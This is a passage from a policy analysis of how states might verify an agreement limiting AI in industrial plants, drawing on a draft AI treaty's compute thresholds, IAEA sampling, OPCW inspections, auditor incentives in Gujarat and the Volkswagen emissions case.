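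Another weakness of a cap by value is that the inputs a network buys from outside may be easy to replace. A network that buys half its inputs from outside might be buying sand, coal and office furniture. A country might also build plants to make the missing inputs, leave them idle and start them within weeks. A network would be far more dependent if it had to buy all its controllers from abroad, even if these were only 3% of its costs. An agreement could name a few such parts that a network may never make for itself. To break that limit, a country would have to build a factory for them, which could take years and would be hard to hide.

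No treaty or law seems to cap self-supply, and a cap would hardly affect most firms. It would restrict the networks it is meant for, which are those that are expanding quickly and could do so more cheaply by making their own equipment.

### Computing power

The most detailed proposal for limiting AI by treaty is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American organisation that studies extreme risks from AI. The paper drafts an agreement, led by the United States and China, to prevent artificial superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. The agreement's limits on training would apply to companies that train robots as well as those that train chatbots, although it was not written for factories.

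The draft measures training in floating-point operations, or FLOP, which are single steps of arithmetic. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but they argue that nobody can reliably predict that before training it. They propose these thresholds:

| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Reporting in advance, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the training site, and possible monitoring |
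| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10²³ FLOP | Ban |

The draft also requires parties to declare any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 H100s and open it to monitoring. The H100 is an AI chip made by Nvidia, and 16 of them cost about $500,000 in 2025. Together they can do about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so reaching 10²² operations takes about a week at full speed. Reaching 10²⁴ takes two years, so a banned run on an undeclared cluster of this size would be very slow.

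Most models in plants would fall far below these thresholds. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per parameter for each item of data. A furnace model with a million parameters, trained on a billion sensor readings, would need about 6 × 10¹⁵ FLOP. That is less than a millionth of the lowest threshold, and one H100 at full speed could finish the training in about six seconds. The draft would let a company train that model and give it complete control of the furnace.

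General models that control many kinds of robots are much larger. A training run that used 50,000 hours of H100 time at 40% of each chip's full speed would take about 7 × 10²² FLOP, seven times the monitoring threshold. The developer would have to give the inspectors access to its code and training data, which might include video from customers' factories. A run twice as large would reach 1.4 × 10²³ FLOP. The draft would ban that run if it built on a model that existed before the agreement, but would allow it with approval if the developer had started from scratch. These figures are illustrative, and only a developer's published total could show where a particular robot model falls.

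A company might get permission even for a training run above the limit. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues allows exemptions for activities that its technical body considers safe, such as self-driving vehicles, so a driverless haul truck could probably qualify. A company could also keep using many existing large models, because the draft restricts training much more than use. If one of those models can already plan a smelter's work, the thresholds would not prevent that use.

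The draft's rule on chip clusters might unintentionally cover factories that use robots. It counts chips in the same place towards the cluster limit, whether or not they work together. If each robot carried a chip with a tenth of an H100's capacity, 161 robots in one building would exceed the limit, and their factory would become a declared AI facility. The draft also asks parties to avoid keeping AI chips alongside ordinary computers, which are everywhere in a factory. An agreement on industry would need to treat chips inside robots differently from chips in a data centre.

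Engineers could usually agree on how much computing a run used if they had its records. A few servers in a basement, unlike a large data centre, can't be seen from outside. The breakout time is harder to judge. A country with 1,000 H100s running at 40% of full speed could complete a 10²⁴ FLOP run in about a month. A plant could break out even faster by copying in a model that someone else had trained. Better methods also weaken fixed thresholds. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. After four years at that rate, a run of about 1.2 × 10²² FLOP would achieve what now takes 10²⁴. They therefore propose restricting AI research too, which would greatly expand an agreement about factories.

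### The limits side by side

The answers in this table are judgements, and all of them depend on how carefully the parties write the clause.

| Limit | Would two engineers agree? | Visible from outside? | Time to undo | Useful work lost | Closest rule today |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Only with a list of safety functions | No | An hour, or days if the equipment is hard-wired | Better detection of people and hazards | EU law regulates such models but allows them |
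| Authority | On whether an approval exists, but not always on whether a person really decided | No | A minute, or days if the model has no connection to the controller | Little for slow decisions, a lot for fast ones | Voluntary guidance |
| Connection | Usually | Partly, from network traffic | Minutes | Remote repairs, quick updates, models run by the vendor | Voluntary guidance |
| Quantity | On robots, mostly; on output without workers, rarely | Partly, from trade and sales records | Days to months | A great deal | A port labour contract |
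| Self-supply | Not without fixed prices and a list of plants | Partly, from trade data and new factories | Weeks if idle plants exist, otherwise years | Little for ordinary firms | None known |
| Computing power | Usually, with access to records | Large data centres only | About a month with 1,000 H100s, less with a copied model | Little in most plants, more for general robot models | A draft treaty |

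Limits on authority and connections cost little and are fairly clear, but a plant can undo either almost at once. A ban on making certain parts, which would limit self-supply, could take years to undo, but the parties would struggle to define the self-supply network. A single limit is therefore a poor basis for an agreement. Two states might require approval for changes at each site, where a breach would do limited harm, and reserve the harder negotiations over self-supply for the few plants that make robots and controllers.

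### An optimiser that does not learn

Many plants already use conventional optimisers. An engineer writes equations that describe a furnace, and the software solves them to find the cheapest temperature that still gives good metal, without learning from data. A clause that covers only learned models would let this software change the temperature all day without approval, but a person would have to approve the same change if a learned model chose it.

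Whether a limit should treat optimisers that use written equations differently from those that use learned models depends on the reason for the limit. Concern about unpredictable behaviour is a reason to separate them, because engineers can read the equations and work out what the optimiser will do. The difference is irrelevant to an operator who has lost her job, and a wrong equation can damage a furnace as badly as a wrong prediction.

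The boundary is also blurred. Engineers often take a few of the numbers in their equations from past readings, which is a simple form of learning. A company could also train a large model, record its answers for a million combinations of temperature and pressure, and give the controller only the resulting table. The controller would look up numbers without containing a learned model. To close this gap, the clause would have to cover any values that came from a learned model, and an inspector would need to know how the table was made as well as what it contains.

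Broader definitions create other problems. Scher and colleagues define AI partly as a system that performs tasks requiring planning or "taking actions in physical, social or cyber domains". They admit that this may be too broad and want to exclude obviously safe software, such as spellcheck or image recognition, but they kept the definition broad because researchers might otherwise switch to a method that the treaty didn't mention. In a factory, though, image recognition is not always harmless, since it may be used to stop a saw when a hand comes near. The European Union also counts some systems that involve no model training as high-risk AI, but its data quality rules apply only to the data used to test them.

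For the 200 sites, the best solution may be to cover any software that changes a listed setting, but exempt conventional programs that each site declares on the first day. A program would lose its exemption when somebody altered it. The EU's grace period for high-risk AI is similar. If a maker has lawfully put one unit of a model on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling that model until the design changes significantly. Declaring every program would take a lot of work, but it would save inspectors from arguing at every furnace about what counts as learning.

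### An operator who approves 400 suggestions

Suppose a model suggests 400 changes to a furnace during an eight-hour shift and one operator approves them all. She has 72 seconds for each if she does nothing else. The log contains 400 approvals with her name and the correct times. One engineer would call this compliance, and the other would say that nobody can properly consider a furnace change in 72 seconds.

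CISA and its partner agencies warn in their guidance that operators who rely heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI has missed, and may lose the skill to run the equipment themselves. The agencies suggest that operators ask for clear documentation of how the AI reaches its outputs, but say it is an open question whether current tools for explaining AI are good enough for operational technology.

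A cap on approvals would be easy to check. A limit of 40 per person per shift would give an operator 12 minutes for each, but the plant would need ten people to approve 400 changes. Approving a range would require fewer people, such as letting the model move the temperature between 1,240 and 1,260 °C until the end of the shift. One careful decision could then replace hundreds of hurried ones. The parties would have to set a maximum width, since a range of 1,000 to 1,500 °C would leave the model effectively unrestricted.

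A checker could also test whether operators are paying attention by adding five clearly bad suggestions to the 400, with software that discards them if anyone approves them. An operator who has an 80% chance of catching each such error, independently of the others, has only about a 1 in 3,000 chance of missing all five. If she approves all five, her approvals are probably a formality. A low refusal rate on ordinary suggestions is weaker evidence of inattention, because the model's suggestions may be good.

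### A planner that works through an ordinary controller

An inspector could open every controller at a smelter and find only conventional programs, while a model at head office determined what they did. Each night the model might choose the next day's ore and furnace temperature and send these settings to the plant's controllers to carry out. A clause that covered only models running inside equipment would miss this arrangement. The broader definition of embedded AI covers it, because the model plans the smelter's work.

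The definition is harder to apply if the planner doesn't specify a temperature. Suppose it orders 900 tonnes of copper by Friday, and a conventional scheduling program works out how hot the furnace must be. The new temperature depends on the model's decision, but so does almost everything else at the plant. The agreement therefore has to define when the model's influence counts as an instruction. A practical choice is the first order that the plant's software will carry out without a person, which in this case is the order for 900 tonnes. A manager could approve it as it passed from the business network to the plant network. The same rule would work for the dispatch system that sends forty trucks to another part of the pit, since someone would approve the new plan rather than each truck's journey.

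An engineer could also ask a large language model to write the controller's program, then load the program and never use the model again. No learned model would then run at the plant or send it instructions, but code written by one would set every temperature the furnace reached. Loading the code could count as a change of settings that needs approval, but the engineer would have to understand the code she was approving, and it might run for ten years.

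## How much certainty verification can give

When two states agree on a limit, neither can be completely sure that the other is keeping to it, so each has to decide how sure it needs to be. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, offers governments only "credible assurances" (*Safeguards Glossary*, 2022), because absolute assurance is impossible.

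A government could judge a verification scheme by how likely it is to detect a breach, how soon it would do so, how often it would raise a false alarm, and how much secret information it would expose. Improving one of these often worsens another. If foreign inspectors visit a smelter more often, they catch more breaches, but they also raise more false alarms and learn more about how the smelter works.

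### How many sites to visit

If inspectors can't visit all 200 sites in the invented agreement every year, they can pick some at random. The IAEA has a formula for how many they need:

n = N(1 − b^(1/d))

Here N is the number of sites, d is the number in breach, and b is the chance of missing all the sites in breach that the parties will accept. The number of sites to visit is n, rounded up. If inspectors visit a fraction n/N of the sites, each site in breach has a 1 − n/N chance of not being visited, and the chance that all d are missed is about (1 − n/N)^d. Setting that equal to b and solving for n gives the formula.

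The IAEA's *Safeguards Technical Manual* (1982) applies it to containers of uranium. In one example, a fuel plant holds 12,000 containers with 20 kg in each, and inspectors want a 95% chance of noticing if 1,500 kg is missing. A thief who wanted to tamper with as few containers as possible would empty 75, so d is 75 and the inspectors need to check 470.

This table gives the number of visits that the 200 sites would need for the same 95% chance (b = 0.05).

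| Sites in breach | Visits, if a visit always finds the breach | Visits, if it finds the breach half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 12 | 24 |
| 10 | 52 | 104 |
| 2 | 156 | More than 400 |
| 1 | 190 | More than 800 |

The formula slightly overstates the number because inspectors don't visit the same site twice, so their chances improve as they work through the list. The exact numbers for 10 and 2 sites are 51 and 155. *Comparison of an Exact to an Approximate Sample Size Calculation* found that the exact number is never more than three below the IAEA's in any case that matters for nuclear safeguards.

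Visits that can miss a breach are a much bigger problem. With two sites in breach and a 50% chance of finding each, inspectors who went to all 200 sites would still miss both a quarter of the time, so they would need a second round of visits. Even the figures in the last column may be too optimistic. They are calculated as if repeat visits were independent, but whatever hid a breach from the first inspector could easily hide it from the second.

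The choice of sites also has to stay secret until the last moment. A party that knew which 52 sites inspectors would visit could cheat at the other 148. Without that knowledge, it would gain little from how it spread its breaches among mines, smelters and ports, as long as inspectors visited about 26% of each. The 1982 manual tests three ways of spreading a theft across seven groups of containers, and the chance of missing the theft stays between 4.3% and 4.9%.

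The hardest number to choose is d. In nuclear verification, it comes from physics. The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, as roughly the amount that could make a bomb, and d is that amount divided by the contents of one container. Industrial AI has no equivalent threshold. People worried about accidents might want to catch a single furnace, which would take 190 visits, while those worried about runaway growth might not care until 50 plants were involved, which would take 12. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) concludes from nuclear history that good verification avoids worst-case thinking. A state that insisted on catching any single breach among 200 sites would need to inspect almost all of them, and might end up with no agreement.

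### False alarms

A gap in a smelter's records may be an honest mistake, whereas an empty uranium container is hard to explain innocently. If one visit in 100 to a compliant site found an apparent breach, such as an approval that the computer stored a minute late, 52 visits would have a 41% chance of producing at least one false alarm, and 156 visits would have a 79% chance.

Suppose a government had put the chance of cheating at ten sites at 5%. With 52 visits a year, and assuming visits always find real breaches, an alarm would raise that estimate only to about 11%, so the government should not panic. The IAEA's manual suggests checking every item in the group after finding a defect, or letting the operator correct its records before another inspection. Either would resolve most alarms caused by slow clocks, but waiting for a second inspection also gives a cheating plant time to hide evidence.

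### Sites that nobody declared

The formula covers only the sites on the list. If a party runs a 201st smelter that it failed to declare, inspectors could visit the other 200 every week and never find it. Inspectors can check that a declaration is correct by comparing the listed sites with the party's descriptions. Checking that it is complete is harder, because they have to look for missing sites without knowing where to look.

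The IAEA mainly watched declared facilities until the 1990s, when undeclared nuclear material and activities came to light in some countries that had accepted safeguards on all their nuclear material. In response, the agency adopted the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, under which countries also report on other things, including their uranium mines. When a country has accepted both the safeguards and the protocol, the IAEA may conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use, as it first did in 1999. That conclusion still depends partly on finding no sign of undeclared activity, which is weaker evidence than finding that a container is full.

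A smelter would be difficult to hide, since it needs ore, roads and a great deal of electricity. But a party can declare the smelter and falsely say that it uses no learned model, because the plant looks the same from outside either way.

The invented agreement has an even simpler gap, because it limits only the sites the two states chose to list. A party could move an unapproved model to an unlisted plant without breaking any rule. The states could close this gap by covering every plant above a certain size, say 20 megawatts of power draw, and checking the list against electricity and trade records. Those records would make unlisted plants fairly easy to find, but they would not reveal undeclared models. Plant workers are the people most likely to know about such models, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) includes whistleblower protection as one of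 its four ways to check on AI developers and operators.

### Breakout time

Detecting a breach is most useful if others can respond before the violator benefits from it, so breakout time sets a deadline for inspectors. The IAEA's closest equivalent is conversion time, how long a country would need to turn nuclear material into metal parts for a bomb if it had already built and tested everything else. The agency estimates 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, one to three months if the material is in irradiated fuel, and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors therefore have to notice missing material sooner when it needs less work to become bomb parts.

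A party can break most limits on software with hardly any work. An administrator can switch off the approval step in about a minute, and an update can switch it off at all 200 sites overnight. Making the party delete the model wouldn't help much, because a copy may fit on a pocket-sized drive. Breaking a limit on machines or buildings takes more work. To build a second smelter, a country has to order the steel, pour the foundations and connect the power. A software update can't do any of that, although it might get more metal out of the existing smelter.

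A party can also restore a software limit quickly. If inspectors give a day's notice, the plant can put the approval step back before they arrive, and the inspectors will then have to rely on whatever the plant's records show about the day before.

No practical schedule of visits would be frequent enough to detect a breach within a breakout time of one minute. If ten sites are in breach and inspectors make one visit a week, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the ten by the end of the year, but only a 19% chance in the first four weeks.

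A party that gains a forbidden capability doesn't benefit from it immediately. A furnace that runs without approvals for a week saves a shift manager a few hours. Even in Binder's fastest estimate, a fully automated economy takes nine months to double, so a country that broke a limit on growth would need months or years to pull far ahead, and its rivals could discover the breach a few months late without falling far behind. Safety limits don't allow that delay, since one bad setting can wreck a furnace within an hour. Inspectors who discover such a breach afterward can't prevent it, but they may deter it if plant managers expect to be found out.

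### Three inspections or seven

In early 1963 the United States and the Soviet Union were negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so the ban would have needed on-site inspections. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, proposed three a year, while Washington wanted seven. Mark Daley, writing in the online magazine War on the Rocks in August 2026, recommends this episode to anyone designing limits on AI. Each government had based its number on a political judgement about how much doubt it could accept, given that every inspection was also a chance to spy. Neither number, he points out, came from a seismologist. The two governments never agreed on a full ban, and the treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests.

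Neither three nor seven inspections would have given much certainty on their own. If 100 tremors a year had looked suspicious and five had been tests (both numbers are invented), three random inspections would have had a 14% chance of catching at least one test, and seven would have had a 31% chance. Inspectors would have improved their chances by going to the most suspicious tremors first, but considerable doubt would have remained.

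Daley's main claim is that solving one problem in verifying AI can make another worse. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China declare every large training run in advance. To check whether a run stayed below the threshold, inspectors might ask how many chips a data centre has, how they are connected and how heavily they are used. A rival could also learn from the answers how fast the country could mobilise its computing power and where the bottlenecks are. If inspectors see less, they have more doubt, and opponents of the agreement at home can use that doubt to demand more access. Better analysis software doesn't resolve this, because a program that can detect a banned run can also extract secrets from data that looked harmless. A rival could even store the data and analyse it years later with a better program.

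Verification is hardest where permitted and forbidden work share a building. Daley cites the arms control scholars Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who compare missile silos with biotechnology. Satellites can find and count silos, but a fermenter may produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. Daley places AI data centres somewhere between the two. A smelter under the invented agreement is closer to the fermenter, because the model is allowed to recommend a new temperature but not to set it, and the same computer could do either.

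The smelter's records would also expose sensitive information. A minute-by-minute temperature log comes close to revealing how the plant makes its metal, and even a monthly count of approved changes shows when the plant was idle. Someone who combined such counts from 200 sites with satellite images and electricity data might work out which parts of a country's industry would fail first in a war.

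Daley thinks an agreement needs what he calls filterability. Inspectors should be able to learn whether a party complied without learning its other secrets, and the party should be able to check what the inspectors collected, kept and passed on. A smelter could report just the number of changes made without a matching approval, which should be zero every month. A rival would learn almost nothing about the metal from these reports, but would have to trust the program that counted the changes. Daley calls it conjecture whether filtering can work for large AI data centres against a hostile state. It seems more likely to work for an ordinary smelter, whose secrets are mostly commercial, and less likely for a robot factory that supplies an army.

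### The more hopeful view

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, a July 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states could verify many AI agreements without speculative advances in technology. But the agreements that the report rates as verifiable today mostly involve sharing, such as pooling money and equipment for a common goal or telling another country about AI risks, rather than limits on AI. According to the report, rules on what data centres may compute cannot be verified today but could be after five years of serious effort. Over the same period, verification of rules on AI-enabled weapons would improve only from "very limited" to "limited".

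Under the plan for data centres, states would install devices built solely for verification. They would also set up a shared data centre, checked by both sides, where they could run tests on secret data without revealing it.

Harack and colleagues make four pessimistic assumptions. They assume that developers will be able to spread the training of a large model over many small data centres with little loss, and that algorithms may quickly improve to achieve far more with the same computing. They also assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties may have to govern even that work in detail. A conclusion that holds under these assumptions deserves more trust than one that depends on favourable conditions. But the assumption that governments will make five years of serious effort is optimistic, and there is little sign of that effort yet. The AI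 dialogue and incident channel that the United States and China agreed on in September have no verification or enforcement mechanisms, according to War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026).

Other experts disagree about the technology. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)*, are also hopeful, and argue that the development and deployment of the most advanced AI can be constrained in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI, which assessed catastrophic AI risks for the US government, told Shapira, in *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, that nobody today has the technology to check with confidence that China has stopped. His view is compatible with the Oxford report's "no" for data centres today, so the dispute is about the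 next few years. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports in a brief that expert estimates for building verification into AI hardware range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility". That range shows how widely experts disagree, but the brief is not fully independent support for Harack and Trager's view, because they took part in the expert discussion behind it.

### From data centres to thousands of plants

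The Oxford plan relies on chips because they are physical and a state can control them. Advanced AI chips also come from very few places, with TSMC making about 90% of them, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. But factory controllers come from many manufacturers, and a small AI model for a furnace can run on an ordinary computer. Checking a device's software through attestation, a statement signed by the device's own hardware, is therefore a much larger job across thousands of plants than in a few hundred data centres.

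The plan's devices for checking computing in data centres could still help. If a large model in a data centre plans a smelter's work, the devices might record what the model ordered, although they wouldn't show whether anyone at the smelter approved it. Harack and colleagues make an exception for mobile devices in sensitive uses, such as weapons, where they expect verification to stay extremely difficult. That exception may not apply to haul trucks, which are mobile but carry far fewer state secrets than missiles, or to smelters, which are fixed. The UN board includes the use of AI in a particular industry among the things that states might verify, but it gives healthcare, finance and the military as examples and does not explain how the checks would work.

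Daley's warning about secrets concerns a small number of sites that each hold extremely valuable ones, but it also applies to factories in a different form. Most plants have less to hide, so their owners may accept inspectors more readily. The danger is in collecting records on thousands of plants in one place, because together they would describe a country's whole economy. Inspectors who examine a sample and take away only their conclusions would reduce that danger.

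Sampling also lets inspectors detect widespread cheating with few visits, even when there are many plants. If 5% of 10,000 plants are in breach, 60 visits give a 95% chance of finding at least one, compared with 52 visits if there are only 200 plants and the same share are in breach. If only ten of the 10,000 are in breach, inspectors need 2,589 visits. A country that fears a rival's secret industrial build-up would be looking for hundreds of plants, so it could learn a lot from 60 visits, provided that a visit to a cheating plant usually exposes the cheating. Sampling is much less useful for finding one dangerous furnace, and a country worried about that would have to rely on the regulators and workers who are already there.

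## Inspections and audits

A foreign government that does not want to rely on a plant's own regulators and workers has to send somebody. That person could inspect the equipment and its connections, audit the plant by reading its records and questioning its managers, or test the AI system by giving it a set of inputs and recording what it does. People often call all three an audit, which is misleading because a plant that passes one can fail the others.

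The table gives the evidence that each activity could produce about the approval rule at the 200 sites.

| Activity | What a visitor could establish | What would stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection of the site | Which computers can send settings to the furnace, and whether the approval software stands between them and the model | Last week's connections, and planning models at head office |
| Audit of documents and management | Whether each recorded change has an earlier approval, and whether the person named was at work | Changes that nobody recorded, and approvals that someone invented later |
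| Test of the AI system | Whether the system can change a setting without approval in the conditions that the tester tries | Its behaviour in other conditions or after an update |

An auditor who compared approvals with the payroll might find a change approved in a manager's name while she was on holiday. The rule on large orders suits an audit best, because the supplier also keeps an invoice, which the plant can't easily alter. An inspection or a test would be better at finding a hidden connection between a model and a controller, since nobody would record it.

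### Visits to working chemical plants

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the closest precedent for inspecting industrial AI because its inspectors visit ordinary factories that make legal products. The treaty took effect in 1997 and has 193 member states. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks that they comply.

The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts chemicals into three lists, called schedules. Schedule 1 contains nerve agents and other chemicals with few peaceful uses. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, which is used to make both ink and mustard gas. Schedule 3 includes phosgene, a First World War poison gas that the plastics industry now uses in large quantities. The treaty also covers other plants that make more than a certain quantity of organic chemicals, because some could switch to making weapons even if their current products are harmless.

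Member states must declare the relevant chemicals and facilities every year (OPCW, *Submission of Annual Declarations on Past Activities for 2024 and 2025*, 2026). Companies report to a national authority, which passes the information to The Hague. The British authority is part of an energy ministry, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act*. By the end of 2024, governments had declared 5,502 industrial facilities, of which 5,072 were open to inspection (OPCW, 2025).

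Many declarations are late or contain errors. Only 76 of the 102 states that reported on their past activities in 2024 did so on time. The declarations for 567 of 807 larger shipments of listed chemicals between member states showed discrepancies. Inspectors also made three visits to plants that turned out not to qualify for inspection. Most of this is probably carelessness. A register of every AI model at 200 sites would surely have similar errors, so a missing model would be a reason to ask questions but only occasionally a sign of cheating.

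The OPCW gives at least 48 hours' notice before a routine visit to a Schedule 2 plant and at least 120 hours before one to a Schedule 3 or general-category plant. Inspectors tour the site, agree a plan, look at the equipment and compare the plant's records with its declaration. They seldom take samples and did so on only six industry visits in 2024. They recorded no case that year of what the OPCW calls an uncertainty, but they found issues that needed further attention on 11 visits, and after 108 visits they recommended that declarations include more information.

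The OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 countries in 2025, the latest full-year total, according to its *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026). Eleven were at Schedule 1 facilities, 49 at Schedule 2 plants, 10 at Schedule 3 plants and 130 at plants in the general category. The OPCW concentrates on the most dangerous chemicals. In 2024 it inspected 39% of Schedule 1 facilities but only 3% of general plants. At that rate, the average general plant would wait about 32 years for an inspection.

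The treaty also caps the number of visits a country must accept each year to its Schedule 3 and general plants at three plus 5% of the plants it has declared, up to a maximum of 20. If each party to the hypothetical agreement had 100 sites and accepted the same cap, inspectors could make eight visits in each country, or 16 in total. If ten sites were in breach, 16 visits would have about a 57% chance of reaching at least one of them, compared with 95% for the 52 visits in the sampling calculation. The parties would have to accept more doubt or negotiate a much higher cap.

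Inspectors may make fewer visits than planned if a treaty's members don't pay for them. The OPCW made 241 industry inspections a year from 2015 to 2019, about 80 a year in 2020 and 2021, and 200 in each of the last two full years. It planned 210 for 2026, but the Director-General warned in March that this might not be possible. The Straits Times' *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (2026) reported in November that the organisation was missing a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of unpaid American contributions, and would pause operations in December. The British Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties* says the revised budget for 2027 still provides for 241 inspections. An AI inspectorate with only two paying members would be even more vulnerable to missed payments,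 since either member could stop the inspections by withholding its share. The parties could reduce that risk by paying several years' costs in advance.

### Challenge inspections and managed access

Routine inspections cover only declared plants. If one member state suspects another of hiding something, it can request a challenge inspection at any site on the other's territory, declared or not. The suspected state has no right to refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of its 41 members vote within 12 hours that the request is frivolous or abusive.

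The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border or airport. It must take them to the edge of the site within 36 hours of their arrival in the country, and let them inside within 108 hours. A host that used all the time available could keep them out for five days after the notice. In the meantime, the inspectors may watch the exits and check departing vehicles. These checks help if the evidence is a tank of chemicals, but an engineer could delete a model or send it to another city without anything passing through the gate.

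No OPCW member state appears ever to have requested a challenge inspection. The organisation received no request in 2024, and its Director-General mentioned none in his March 2026 review of its work. Governments probably hesitate because they would be publicly accusing another state of a grave breach, and would look foolish if inspectors found nothing. The right to request an inspection may still deter cheating, but there is no record of how well these inspections work against a host that wants to delay. An AI agreement could make inspections easier to request by giving each party a fixed number of short-notice visits a year, which it could use without making an accusation.

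Delaying an inspection can mean losing evidence even when the government is cooperating, as happened in Syria. In August 2025, experts from the former regime's chemical weapons programme told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW and the new authorities postponed a visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said someone had removed them on 24 December and a local scrapyard had reportedly destroyed them. Inspectors found parts at the scrapyard that may have come from the cylinders, and the Syrian authorities opened an investigation.

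Chemicals can leave traces for years. Inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a Syrian research centre in 2018 and were still asking for an explanation in 2024. A deleted model may leave traces on a disk or in a backup, but somebody can replace the disk. Inspectors looking for unapproved software would therefore have to arrive much sooner than those looking for a nerve agent.

A host has legitimate secrets, so the Chemical Weapons Convention provides for managed access during a challenge inspection. The host may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment and limit sample analysis to whether listed chemicals are present. It may let inspectors choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of opening them all. If it gives less than full access, it must make every reasonable effort to address the suspicion with other evidence.

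Most of these rules would suit a smelter, but the Convention lets a host log off its computers and switch off devices that display data, which would undermine an inspection of AI. Inspectors at a chemical plant could still look at the pipes, but most of the evidence about who changed a smelter's furnace temperature is on its computers. An agreement on AI would need a narrower right to hide information. For example, the smelter could cover the temperatures but leave the time of each change visible. Inspectors could then pick 20 changes and ask to see the approval for each one. They would learn whether people had approved those changes without learning how the smelter makes its metal.

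### Who chooses and pays the auditor

Clothing brands and retailers already commonly use audits of documents and management to judge factories in their supply chains that they don't own. In August 2012, the Italian certification company RINA certified Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, under SA8000, a labour standard that covers health and safety. About three weeks later, a fire there killed more than 250 people. Locked exits and barred windows trapped many of them, as Walsh and Greenhouse reported for the New York Times in *Certified Safe, a Factory in Karachi Still Quickly Burned* (2012).

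RINA, whose local partner had visited the factory, defended its work. A Pakistani court later found that arsonists had started the fire, but the exits should have let people out whoever started it. A factory can unlock a door for an auditor and lock it again the next day, and it can restore an approval step just as briefly. Under such schemes, the factory also usually pays for its own certificate, so an auditor who fails too many factories may lose customers.

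A randomised trial in Gujarat, India, tested what happens when auditors no longer depend on the firms they audit (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Industrial plants there had been choosing and paying the private auditors who measured their pollution and reported it to the state regulator. The researchers randomly divided 473 plants into two groups, and plants in the control group kept hiring their own auditors.

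At the other plants, the researchers and the regulator assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technical staff then repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles of soot and dust), when the true share was 59%. A suspicious number of their readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more honestly under the new ones, which suggests that auditors' incentives mattered more than their character.

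Emissions also fell at plants under the new rules, by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the control group, or about a fifth of the usual spread between plants. Most of this modest fall came from the worst polluters. The researchers introduced most of the changes together, so their results don't show how much each one contributed.

Extra inspections did much less. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018) describes a related experiment in which the same four economists and the regulator increased inspections at randomly chosen plants in Gujarat. Compliance improved only slightly. The regulator's staff already used their judgement to visit the worst polluters, so the extra visits found few more. An AI inspectorate would probably do best to choose some sites at random, so that every site might be inspected, and others because of a tip or a strange record.

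The two states in the invented agreement could copy most of the Gujarat system by paying auditors from a joint fund, assigning them by lottery and rechecking a fifth of their work. Suppose one auditor covers ten sites and falsifies the reports on five. If a second auditor rechecks two of the ten sites at random, there is a 78% chance that at least one of them has a falsified report.

Rechecking an audit would be harder at a smelter than in Gujarat, where an engineer could take a new reading from the same chimney. A second auditor at a smelter might just read the same false approvals again, so a useful recheck would need other evidence, such as private interviews with the operators on duty that week. A union could also commission its own audit if its labour contract gave it that right.

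### What Volkswagen's laboratory tests missed

A regulator that tests embedded software on a known date and in known conditions may learn only how the software behaves in such tests. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed official laboratory tests in the United States for years because their engine software detected when a test was probably under way and then ran the emissions controls fully. On the road, it let the cars pollute far more. Engineers had written the software to behave this way, and it contained no learned model.

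Researchers discovered the difference by measuring cars in normal use. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, commissioned a team at West Virginia University to put portable instruments in three diesel cars and drive them on American roads, including a trip from Los Angeles to Seattle and back. Thompson, Carder and colleagues reported in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014) that a Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly met it on the road as well, so faulty instruments were an unlikely explanation.

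High readings did not prove cheating, and Volkswagen at first offered other explanations and a recall. California's regulators kept testing, and federal and state officials refused to approve the company's 2016 models. Volkswagen then admitted what the software did. The US government issued a notice of violation in September 2015, about 16 months after the university published its results. The notice covered roughly 482,000 cars, dating back to the 2009 model year.

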